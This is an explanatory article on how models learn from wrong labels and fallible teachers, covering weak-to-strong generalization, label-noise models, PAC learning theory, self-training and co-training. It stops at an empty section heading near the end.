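# Learning from imperfect labels and imperfect teachers in machine learning

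## What it means for a student to surpass its teacher

In supervised learning, a program works out a rule from examples that already carry an answer, or label. In practice, some labels are wrong, although textbooks usually start by assuming they are all correct. Real labels come from tired annotators, old databases, rough rules of thumb and, increasingly, other models. A model trained on such labels can still end up more accurate than their source. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) cites reports of this effect from 2006 onwards. It drew much wider attention in 2023, when researchers at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones.

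The teacher is whatever supplies the training labels, whether a person, a crowd, a hand-written rule or another model. The student is the model that trains on those labels. A pseudolabel is a label produced by a model or rule and used in training as if it were true. Neither role implies a particular level of skill, so a teacher may be a simple keyword filter and its student may be far more capable.

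### Labels, training and true error

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) illustrates the basic set-up with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph is an input, and its label is "cat" or "dog". Inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an unknown function, the ground truth, gives the correct label for each. The learner chooses a function from a set called its hypothesis class. For a simple learner, this class might contain every rule that separates cats from dogs with a straight line on a plot of two measurements of the picture. For a neural network, it contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

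Training picks a member of the class that disagrees with as few of the training labels as possible. (Neural networks in practice minimise a smooth substitute for that count, such as cross-entropy, which also takes account of how confident each prediction is.)

True error is the probability that the chosen function mislabels a new input from the same distribution. Diochnos distinguishes this from the disagreement rate, the probability that the function differs from a label that may itself be wrong. The two are equal when the labels are correct but can differ when the teacher makes mistakes, and training can measure only the disagreement rate. So when a student correctly labels a training example that its teacher got wrong, training counts the student's answer as a mistake.

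### How labels go wrong

*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) attributes wrong labels to poor information, expert mistakes, disagreement among experts, and encoding errors. Estimates cited in the paper put encoding errors at around 5% of entries in real databases. For theory, the cause of an error matters less than what its probability depends on.

The simplest model of label errors, random classification noise, flips every label independently with the same probability. That probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information. For example, an annotator might mislabel one photograph in five through inattention, whatever the photograph shows.

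In class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends only on the true class. For example, an annotator might mislabel dogs as cats more often than cats as dogs. The labels are still informative when one of the two error rates exceeds one half, provided that the rates sum to less than one. If 60% of dogs and 10% of cats get the wrong label, the label "dog" is still four times as common among dogs as among cats, so it remains evidence of a dog.

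Under instance-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary with the input. For example, a small long-haired dog photographed from behind may be mislabeled more often than a greyhound in profile. One well-studied version, Massart noise, requires this probability to stay below some fixed bound under one half at every input. The acronyms for types of label noise (NCAR, NAR and NNAR) are not used consistently. Frénay and Kabán put instance-dependent noise under NNAR, while Diochnos puts it under NAR and reserves NNAR for adversarial noise.

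Most of the early mathematics concerns noise that doesn't depend on the input, but the noise in most real datasets probably does. Frénay and Kabán still thought it unclear which model was the most realistic. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) used a hypothesis test and concluded that noise in real-world datasets is unlikely to be class-conditional. This is to be expected, since people make more mistakes on hard cases.

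All of these models describe a random process. A trained model used as a teacher, by contrast, assigns the same label to the same photograph every time if its weights are fixed and it outputs its most probable class. Its flip probability at any one input is then either 0 or 1, and a figure such as "20% error" is only an average over inputs.

Repeated labeling reduces independent errors but not systematic ones. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of photographs independently, their majority answer is wrong on about 6%. A fixed model with the same error rate repeats its mistakes, so asking it five times leaves the error at 20%. Diochnos similarly notes that the model producing pseudolabels may be systematically biased on some part of the domain, and its labels there may be wrong more than half the time. The bound that defines Massart noise does not hold on such inputs, so guarantees that depend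 on it no longer apply.

A fixed model's mistakes are also a function of the input, so another model can in principle learn them. A systematic error is a mistake that a teacher makes in a regular, learnable way on a kind of input. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples from the social sciences: a language model that consistently misclassifies certain topics, or one that does worse on particular linguistic styles. But a deterministic pattern is not always easy to learn. Some of a network's errors near its decision boundary may come from peculiarities of its weights that no other network shares, and a student will find those hard to distinguish from random noise. An error's effect on the student depends on whether the student can predict it from its input.

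### Corrections and new mistakes

The gain is the teacher's true error minus the student's true error. It has an exact decomposition that needs no assumption about how either model came about. The teacher's error consists of the inputs on which both are wrong plus those on which only the teacher is wrong. The student's error consists of the inputs on which both are wrong plus those on which only the student is wrong. Subtract, and the shared mistakes cancel:

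gain = P(teacher wrong, student right) − P(teacher right, student wrong)

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies replacing an old model with a new one, uses "positive flips" for the old model's errors that the new one corrects and "negative flips" for the errors that the new one introduces.

Suppose a teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 photographs. Its student labels 120 of those 200 correctly, repeats the teacher's errors on the other 80, and makes 40 new errors.

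| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Teacher wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The student's error is 12% against the teacher's 20%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The two disagree on 160 photographs. With only two classes, exactly one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the disagreement is the sum of the two terms in the identity and the gain is their difference. A student therefore beats its teacher if and only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements, and it can never gain more than the total amount by which it disagrees. (With three or more classes the identity still holds, but teacher and student can disagree while both are wrong.)

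The gain depends on how the disagreements split, not only on how many there are. If the same 160 disagreements had split 80 and 80, the gain would be zero, and if they had split 40 and 120, the student's error would be 28%. Charikar and colleagues relate the size of the gain to the amount of disagreement, but any such result needs a further assumption that determines how the disagreements split.

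The table also shows why good teachers are hard to beat. The more often a teacher is right, the more chances its student has to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This student corrects 60% of its teacher's mistakes and gets only 5% of the teacher's correct answers wrong. If the teacher's error were 5%, a student with the same two rates would correct 30 mistakes in every 1,000 photographs but add 47 or 48, giving it an error of nearly 7%.

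### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 8 points may be most of what was available or very little of it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI experiments, therefore compare three performances: that of the teacher, that of the student after training on the teacher's labels, and that of the same student model after training on true labels, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

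PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 80%, the student's is 88% and the ceiling is 95%, PGR is 8/15, or about 53%. PGR is 0 when the student matches its teacher, 1 when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its teacher.

For a set of real numbers, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, averaged results over 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. The teachers reached 79.2% accuracy, the students that trained on their labels 82.5%, and the same student models with true labels 86.3%. That is a gain of 3.3 points out of a possible 7.1, or about 46%. (This is a ratio of averages, which need not equal the average of the separate PGRs.)

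PGR can make a trivial gain look impressive when the ceiling is close to the teacher's accuracy, because the denominator is small. With a teacher at 93%, a student at 94.5% and a ceiling of 95%, a 1.5-point gain gives a PGR of 75%. The ceiling is also not a real upper limit. Goel and colleagues found that students of the fallible teachers got 42.2% of the test items right where the teacher had been right and the student model trained on true labels had been wrong. They attribute this to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. Some of it may be only ordinary variation between training runs, but the teachers could plainly contribute something that training on true labels had not. Goel and colleagues calculate that a student would reach 89.2% if it combined everything the teacher got right with everything its own model got right when trained on true labels. Measured against that ceiling,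 the same 3.3-point gain gives a PGR of only 33%.

### Why a perfect copy gains nothing

Suppose that the teacher is a fixed model, that the student's hypothesis class contains the teacher's function, and that the teacher can label an unlimited supply of inputs. An exact copy of the teacher fits these labels perfectly, and any function that differs from the teacher on inputs of positive probability will eventually disagree with a training label. So if training finds the best fit, it returns the teacher. Both terms of the accounting identity are then zero, as are the gain and the PGR. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, concluded that a student of this kind can beat its teacher only by failing at its assigned task of matching the teacher's labels.

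The argument fails if the teacher's errors are random flips. The student cannot predict the flips on new photographs from the photographs themselves, so it cannot reduce its disagreement with the teacher to zero however much data it has. The ground truth gives the least disagreement, because random classification noise leaves the ranking of hypotheses unchanged, as Angluin and Laird proved in 1988. Consider a student whose class contains both the ground truth and the function of some fixed model with 20% error. With unlimited labels, the student ends with 20% error if the labels come from that model but with none if they come from an annotator who flips 20% of them at random, even though the same share of labels is wrong in both cases.

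Experiments support the prediction for fixed teachers. Stanton and colleagues trained a small image network to roughly 85% accuracy on 200 handwritten digits. They then trained an identical network on the first network's outputs for the full set of 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further images. The student came to agree with its teacher on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate, apart from variation between trials. With a larger network and a harder set of photographs, the student was more accurate than its teacher when the training set was small. As the researchers added synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell back towards the teacher's.

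Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found the same pattern in language models. A student larger than its teacher can outperform it when training text is limited, but with enough text the student's loss rises again until it matches the teacher's. They use the copying argument to explain why the student ends up matching the teacher, but acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the student was ever ahead.

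A student can therefore surpass its teacher only if one of these premises fails. Limited data can be enough to produce a gain. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave teacher and student the same class of linear functions and the same training rule, and trained both to full convergence without regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler functions). The student still beat the teacher when the number of pseudolabels was in an intermediate range. Fewer pseudolabels gave it too little signal, and more made it reproduce the teacher's noise.

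The student may also fail to copy the teacher because it cannot represent the teacher's function, because regularisation penalises that function, or because training stops early. A student that has already trained on a great deal of other data may also find the correct rule easier to learn than the teacher's distorted version of it, and Burns and colleagues suggest that the teacher then only has to draw out what the student already knows. This prior knowledge can affect which function the student learns when several fit a limited set of labels about equally well, but under the premises of the copying argument it would make no difference in the end.

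A restriction on the student helps only if it excludes more of the teacher's error than of the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze this for students that learn by linear regression from several teachers at once. The student inherits the part of the teachers' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the teachers' squared errors average 5, so the teachers are equally accurate on average in both. The student's squared error is 3 when the largest component of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it lies inside.

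## Random label errors in learning theory, 1988 to 2019

The earliest theorems about wrong labels deal with random flips, where a student with enough data finds the truth instead of copying its teacher. They quantify how much data that takes. Most of them use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives random labeled examples and two numbers, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a hypothesis whose true error is below ε. It must do this for every distribution of inputs and every ground truth in the class under study. The framework allows occasional failure because a random sample can be very unrepresentative.

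Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching travelers thoroughly. If the official may be wrong 20% of the time, and the authorities want to be 98% sure that one training period is enough, then ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02.

With correct labels and a finite hypothesis class, a learner can discard every hypothesis that contradicts an example and return any that remains. A hypothesis with true error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples are enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 200 examples.

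A single wrong label can ruin this method by eliminating the true rule and perhaps every other rule too. Angluin and Laird therefore proposed choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They showed that this works under random classification noise at any flip rate η (eta) below one half.

### Why random flips preserve the ranking

Take a hypothesis with true error e. With two classes, it can disagree with a noisy label in only two ways. Either the hypothesis is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability e(1 − η), or the hypothesis is right and the label is flipped, which has probability (1 − e)η. (If both are wrong, they agree.) Adding the two gives

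expected disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with a higher true error also has a higher expected disagreement. Noise shrinks the differences between hypotheses but does not change their order. Diochnos points out that this holds even when the ground truth lies outside the hypothesis class, so the best available hypothesis still has the lowest expected disagreement.

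The squeezing is what costs data. A perfect rule and a rule with true error ε differ in expected disagreement by ε(1 − 2η), and the learner must estimate each hypothesis's disagreement to within half that gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives the probability of a worse estimate as at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2) for any one hypothesis. Setting this to δ/|H|, so that the failure probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to at most δ, and solving for m gives

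m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Flip rate η | Disagreement of a perfect rule | Disagreement of a rule with 5% true error | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 23% | about 23,500 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 41% | about 212,000 |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49.1% | about 21 million |

So a teacher who is right only 60% of the time can train a student to any accuracy below 100%, provided that the student's class contains the truth. With 212,000 labels, the student's error is below 5% with probability at least 95%, a gain of more than 35 percentage points. Getting it below 1% takes 5.3 million labels by the same formula. These figures are sufficient, not necessary, and Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The size of the class matters much less than the noise. A million hypotheses instead of a thousand would raise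 the requirement at η = 0.2 from 23,500 to about 38,900. (For infinite classes, a measure of the class's flexibility called the VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm.)

If the hypothesis class does not contain the true function, the student's error tends towards that of the best hypothesis in the class, as it would with true labels. Performance gap recovered therefore tends to 1 at every flip rate below one half, as long as there was a gap to recover. A student whose best hypothesis has 25% error will not surpass an annotator who is wrong 20% of the time, however many labels it gets.

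Angluin and Laird's procedure doesn't need η in advance. If the class contains the true rule, the lowest expected disagreement in the class is exactly η. The procedure starts with 1/4 as a trial upper bound on η and checks whether some hypothesis disagrees with clearly less than that fraction of the labels. If none does, it raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on towards one half, drawing more examples each time. This bounds the teacher's error rate without any verified labels, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the class contains the true rule. A lowest disagreement of 23% could mean a perfect rule and 23% noise, or a best rule with 5% true error and 20% noise, and the noisy labels alone can't distinguish the two cases.

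### Learning from averages

Even with enough data, finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can be impractical. Counting the disagreements of 1,000 hypotheses is easy, but many simple classes contain far too many hypotheses to check one by one. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-hard even for rules of the form "features 1, 4 and 7 are all present". A fast method for it would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which nobody has found any.

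Some classes allow a shortcut. Diochnos gives the example of rules on bit strings that depend only on the number of ones. The learner groups the examples by their number of ones and takes the majority label in each group, which minimises disagreements in a single pass. Angluin and Laird found a different shortcut for logical formulas that combine short clauses with "and". Their algorithm tests each clause separately instead of searching through whole formulas. The formula it returns may not have the fewest disagreements, but its true error is small.

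Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, found a general reason why such methods work. Algorithms that rely on individual examples can fail because of a single wrong label. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* illustrates this with the standard method for learning "and" rules, which starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example violates. One negative example mislabeled as positive can delete conditions that belong in the rule, and the method cannot restore them. A more robust version estimates how often positive examples violate each condition and deletes only those violated at a substantial rate.

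Kearns defined a class of algorithms that work entirely in this second way. They never see an individual example. They can only make statistical queries, which means asking what share of correctly labeled examples has some property, and the answer they receive is accurate to within a stated tolerance. Suppose a query asks what share of photographs with floppy ears show dogs, and the true answer is 90%. If an annotator flips 20% of labels at random, the share labeled "dog" will be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. This is the Angluin-Laird identity again, and it runs backwards just as well:

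true share = (noisy share − η) / (1 − 2η) = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9

A query may also depend on the label for only some inputs. The algorithm can identify those inputs without using any labels, so it applies the correction only to them. If η is unknown, the algorithm runs once for each of many closely spaced candidate values and keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with the noisy labels. The correction magnifies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2η), which is a factor of 5 at η = 0.4. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the algorithm then needs about 25 times as many examples.

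Any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is therefore also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any flip rate below one half. This result covered nearly every class that researchers then knew how to learn efficiently from clean labels. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) note in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that only a few provably noise-tolerant algorithms existed before Kearns's model.

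### The exception: parity

A parity function equals 1 if the number of ones at certain positions in a string of n bits is odd. The learner has to find those positions. With clean labels this is easy, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

No efficient algorithm can learn parity functions from statistical queries alone. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so ruling out one candidate gives no hint of which other candidate is closer. Kearns proved that the true answer to any fixed query hardly varies from one parity function to another. For 100-bit strings drawn uniformly, its standard deviation across all possible targets is at most 2^−51, which is far too small to detect at any practical tolerance. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, explains the same limit in terms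 of dimension, the number of mutually uncorrelated functions in the class. For parity functions on n-bit strings, that number is 2^n, and an efficient query algorithm can handle only polynomially many.

Gaussian elimination also fails, because it adds examples together and each addition compounds the noise. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. At η = 0.2, a sum of ten labels is correct 50.3% of the time. With fifty labels, the probability exceeds ½ by only about four parts in a trillion.

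Yet for 100-bit strings and 20% noise, the Angluin-Laird bound shows that about 1,700 examples contain enough information to identify the correct parity function with a 95% chance of success. This number is small because every wrong parity function has 50% true error, so a loose tolerance is enough to rule it out. But comparing all 2^100 functions would take about 40 trillion years at a billion functions a second.

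Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that learns noisy parity in time 2^O(n/log n), slightly better than the 2^n of exhaustive search. It draws far more examples than the minimum so that it can build each sum it needs from fewer labels. This result gave the first known class that is efficiently learnable with random noise but not from statistical queries. In this somewhat artificial class, the parity depends on only a small initial part of the string. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), 2^O(n/log n) is still the best known form of running time when the noise rate is constant. Diochnos (November 2026) calls the efficient learning of noisy parity a central open problem. Several cryptographic systems depend on the problem being hard.

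The parity problem is an extreme case, but it shows that a large gain can be possible in principle without being achievable in practice. A student that would learn a parity function perfectly from clean labels may do no better than guessing when 20% of the labels are flipped, making it far less accurate than its teacher.

### Flip rates that vary with the input

Under Massart noise, each input x has its own flip rate η(x), up to a fixed bound η below one half. Robert Sloan had described an equivalent model in 1988, in which an adversary chooses which labels to flip within a randomly selected fraction η of the examples.

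The true rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. At an input x where a hypothesis is wrong, it disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x), while the true rule disagrees with probability η(x). The difference is at least 1 − 2η, so each mistake widens the gap in expected disagreement by at least as much as it would if the flip rate were η everywhere. The sample bound from the uniform case therefore still applies if the class contains the true rule.

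However, the other hypotheses may no longer be ranked by their true error. Suppose the annotator flips 40% of labels on hard inputs and none on easy ones. A hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of inputs, all of them hard, disagrees with the labels 2 percentage points more often than the true rule does. One that is wrong on 6% of inputs, all of them easy, disagrees 6 points more often. The first fits the labels better although its true error is higher. If the student's class contains these two hypotheses but not the true rule, more data will make the student more likely to choose the worse one.

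The bound must also hold at every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs whose true labels are both positive. The first appears 10% of the time and has a flip rate of 60%, and the second appears 90% of the time and has a flip rate of 48%. The true rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong, which is still under half, but a rule that calls the first input negative disagrees with only 47.2%.

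Finding a good hypothesis efficiently turned out to be much harder under Massart noise than under uniform noise. Kearns's correction needs a single flip rate, which Massart noise does not have. The test case was the halfspace, a rule that classifies points by which side of a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent they fall on. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces under uniform noise date from the 1990s. Under Massart noise, researchers had no efficient algorithm even for disjunctions, a simple special case, with a flip rate of at most 1% and a target error of 49%.

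Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) solved this problem in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. They proved that it is not enough to replace the count of disagreements with a single convex loss, a bowl-shaped function that a computer can minimise quickly. For any such loss, there are Massart examples on which its minimiser does not usefully beat guessing. Their algorithm uses a convex loss repeatedly. It fits a halfspace that may be poor overall but that, beyond some distance from its boundary, disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the labels. The algorithm keeps the halfspace's predictions for that region, removes the points in it and repeats the process on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces to try in order.

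The final hypothesis is guaranteed to disagree with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues translate this into a true error of up to 2η + ε, whereas the teacher's own true error is the average of η(x) and so is never more than η. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the teacher. For example, a teacher who flips 20% of labels on a hard quarter of the inputs and none elsewhere has a true error of 5%. A student that gets the entire hard quarter wrong and everything else right disagrees with 80% of the labels in that quarter, or 20% of all labels. This student satisfies the guarantee with a true error of 25%.

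The same theorem is much more useful when the teacher is worse. If the flip rate is 20% on every input, the Angluin-Laird identity converts a disagreement of 20% + ε with the noisy labels into a true error of at most ε/0.6, which is nearly perfect when ε is small. The two cases have the same bound η and differ only in how the noise is spread across inputs.

Some of this weakness may be unavoidable for fast algorithms. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020), in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, report a later proof that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible disagreement under Massart noise when the distribution of inputs is unrestricted. For more structured distributions, *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) returns to the stronger goal of recovering the true halfspace to any desired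 accuracy, which earlier algorithms had already achieved for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) shows that Massart noise is no harder than uniform noise when all inputs lie some distance from the boundary.

Tsybakov noise removes the fixed bound and lets the flip rate come arbitrarily close to one half, as it might for photographs that are almost impossible to classify, but it requires such inputs to be rare. For small t, the probability that η(x) is at least ½ − t must not exceed A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and α = ½, at most 10% of inputs have a flip rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% have a rate of 49% or more. An error guarantee of η + ε is no better than random guessing here, because the only valid upper bound η is one half.

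Anagnostides and colleagues also studied the case where each label comes with its flip probability, as when an annotator gives an honest confidence rating. Every class that can be learned efficiently with statistical queries can then be learned efficiently to near-optimal error under both Massart and Tsybakov noise. They suggest that the main obstacle is uncertainty about how the noise is distributed, more than the randomness itself.

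### The independence assumption

For random errors, the theory predicts large gains that depend little on the teacher's skill. A poor teacher slows learning, but the student's eventual error depends on its hypothesis class and on whether it can search that class efficiently. This is still true in principle when the flip rate varies with the input, if the class contains the correct hypothesis, although fast algorithms may do much worse.

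All of this assumes that, given the input, whether its label is flipped is independent of everything else the student can see. In the Massart and Tsybakov models, the flip rate may differ between inputs, but each label is still flipped independently, with probability below one half. The best prediction of the noisy label is therefore the true label.

The assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. Kearns considered a flip rate that changes over time, even jumping between 0 and 1, on a schedule fixed before anyone draws the examples. As long as the average rate stays below one half, learning is no harder than under uniform noise, because the learner can shuffle the examples. An annotator who mislabels every photograph for an hour does no more harm than one who spreads the same number of errors randomly over the day, if that hour's photographs are a random selection. If they are mostly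 greyhounds, the errors depend on the input and the result no longer applies.

A fixed model used as a teacher breaks the assumption completely, because its flip rate is 1 on every input it gets wrong. Under random flips at η = 0.2, a student with 5% true error has an expected disagreement of 23%. If the teacher is a fixed model with 20% error, the same student's disagreement can be anywhere from 15%, when the teacher makes all the student's mistakes too, to 25%, when it makes none of them. A hypothesis that repeats half the teacher's mistakes and makes no others has a true error of 10% and disagrees with 10% of the labels. The ground truth disagrees with 20% of the labels, so a student that minimises disagreement will choose the flawed hypothesis over the ground truth.

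## Models that label data for other models: self-training and co-training, 1965 to 2004

In self-training, a model predicts labels for unlabeled data, and then the same model or a new version of it trains on those predictions. A student that trains on a fixed model's labels may learn some of that model's mistakes instead of the correct labels, and this danger should be greatest when teacher and student are the same model. Engineers have nevertheless used self-training since the 1960s, often with good results.

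Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that detects a fixed but unknown pattern in noisy signals. In one version, a teacher tells the machine each time whether the pattern was there, and the machine converges to the best possible detector. In the other, the machine uses its own decisions in place of the teacher's answers. Scudder showed that this second machine never quite reaches the best detector but does almost as well in any practical case. One would expect a small shortfall, because the machine tends to report the pattern wrongly when the noise happens to resemble it. These wrong labels keep pulling its estimate in the same direction, so more data will not average them out.

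### Bootstrapping from two words

In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky built a well-known later system that learned the senses of ambiguous words, without paying anyone to label examples. To learn whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory, the program started with 7,538 occurrences of the word and two seed words. It labeled occurrences near "life" as the living thing and those near "manufacturing" as the factory. This covered only 188 occurrences, or about 2.5%.

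The program built a ranked list of clues from these 188 occurrences, in which the strongest clue present decides the label. "Animal", "species" and "employee" appeared on the list because they often turn up in the same passages as the seed words. The program applied the list to the remaining occurrences, kept the labels it was confident about, and rebuilt the list from the larger set. It repeated this until the set stopped changing, by which time the seed words were no longer at the top of the list.

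Yarowsky also relied on the fact that a word rarely changes its meaning within a document. In hand-labeled data, a word that occurred more than once in a document had its most common sense in that document 99.8% of the time. His algorithm could therefore copy a confident label to the word's other occurrences in the same document, even if their contexts shared no clue words.

Yarowsky tested the program on 12 ambiguous words. Always choosing the more common sense would have been right 63.9% of the time on average. The program reached 96.5%, against 96.1% for the same kind of clue list trained on hand-labeled examples. The self-trained program had a slight advantage because only it used the document rule. Without that rule, its best average was 95.5%.

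Self-training can help only if the new model differs from the old one, since a perfect copy would be no better. Yarowsky's procedure creates this difference by giving weight to every word in a labeled passage, not just the word that led to the label. A passage that the program labeled because it contains "life" may also contain "species", and the program can then use "species" to label passages in which "life" never appears.

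Mistakes spread in the same way. If a misleading word leads the model to put an occurrence in the wrong class, the model then treats the surrounding words as evidence for that class. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, describes a snowball effect of cascading errors. The usual precaution is to keep only confident predictions, on the assumption that most mistakes lie close to the decision boundary. But the confidence scores come from the same model, and they can be badly wrong when it has seen few true labels.

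Yarowsky's program could withdraw a label if later evidence weakened it, and it usually corrected its early mistakes this way. Some strong clues still remained assigned to the wrong class. Yarowsky tried to correct these by widening the window of surrounding words and randomly varying the confidence threshold. Even so, a bad start could greatly reduce accuracy. With one seed word per sense, the program was right about "sake" (benefit or drink) only 59.6% of the time, although always choosing the more common sense would have scored 82.8%. With seeds from dictionary definitions, it scored 95.8%.

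Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, wrote that the algorithm was still not well understood mathematically nine years after its publication. Abney showed that several variants, though not the original, optimize likelihood or a closely related measure of fit. This explains why the procedure converges, but fitting labels that the model itself supplied does not guarantee that those labels are correct.

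### Two views of the same input

By then, a related method that uses two models had a guarantee. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered the task of recognizing the home pages of university courses. Each page has two views, the words on it and the words in the links that point to it from other pages. In co-training, a separate classifier learns from each view, and each classifier supplies labels for the other.

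Their theorem assumes the following:

- Each view is sufficient by itself. Some function in the first view's hypothesis class gives the correct label on every input, and so does some function in the second view's class.
- The views are independent given the class. Among course pages, the words on a page carry no information about the words in its links, and the same is true among all other pages.
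- A weakly useful predictor h is available on the first view. It labels at least a fraction ε of inputs positive, and those inputs are truly positive at least ε more often than inputs in general. (The number ε can be small, but it may shrink only polynomially as inputs get larger.)

If the second view's class is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise, unlabeled data and h are enough to learn the target to any desired accuracy.

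The proof uses h as the teacher for the second view. Let p be the share of inputs that are positive, c the share that h labels positive, and q the share of those that really are positive. The teacher's error rates on the two classes are

α = P(h negative | truly positive) = 1 − qc/p

β = P(h positive | truly negative) = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

Because the views are independent given the class, these rates stay the same whatever the second view contains. A learner that sees only the link words therefore faces ordinary class-conditional noise. The two rates add up to

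α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) ≤ 1 − 4ε²

The inequality holds because c and q − p are both at least ε, while p(1 − p) is at most ¼. The sum is below one, so the labels are informative.

The theorem assumes an algorithm for uniform noise, but these two rates may differ. The learner can equalize them by flipping some labels. If β is the larger rate, it flips each positive label with probability (β − α)/(1 + β − α). Both error rates then become β/(1 + β − α), which is below one half whenever α + β is below one. A learner that doesn't know α and β can try every possible number of flips and compare the results on held-out examples.

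Blum and Mitchell suggest the word "handouts" as a possible weak predictor of a course page. Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and that 60% of those are course pages. This rule misses 73% of course pages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Its overall error is 20%, barely better than the 22% from always answering "no". The theorem still applies because α + β, the sum of the error rates on the two classes, is 0.78, which is below 1. If the learner flips about 40% of the "no" labels, the error rate becomes 43% on each class. The flips more than double the number of wrong labels, but because the error rate is now the same on both classes, a student that uses only link words can learn from these labels to any accuracy, given enough pages.

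Such a weak teacher is enough because independence makes the unlabeled data extremely informative. Blum and Mitchell note that only four pairs of functions, one for each view, can then agree on every input: the correct pair, its exact reverse, and the two pairs that give every input the same label. The teacher only has to provide enough information to pick out the correct pair. Blum and Mitchell also remark that their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt that web pages satisfy the independence assumption.

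### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tried co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22% of which were course home pages. They set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the program true labels for only 12 of the rest, 3 positive and 9 negative. In each of 30 rounds, each view's classifier picked the page it most confidently judged positive and the three it most confidently judged negative, and added them to a shared training set. The table gives test errors averaged over five random splits. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the two views.

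| | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 12 true labels | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The page classifier ended with half the error of either initial classifier, so it surpassed its teachers. The link classifier hardly improved. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express the target well. If so, the sufficiency assumption failed for the link view.

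The experiment used only one small dataset, and its procedure differed from the theorem's. In the theorem, a classifier for one view labels all the data, and a classifier for the other view learns from those labels in a single step. In the experiment, the two classifiers labeled data for each other over repeated rounds, keeping only confident labels. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), saw no apparent relationship between the theorem and the experiment's procedure.

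### When fixed mistakes behave like noise

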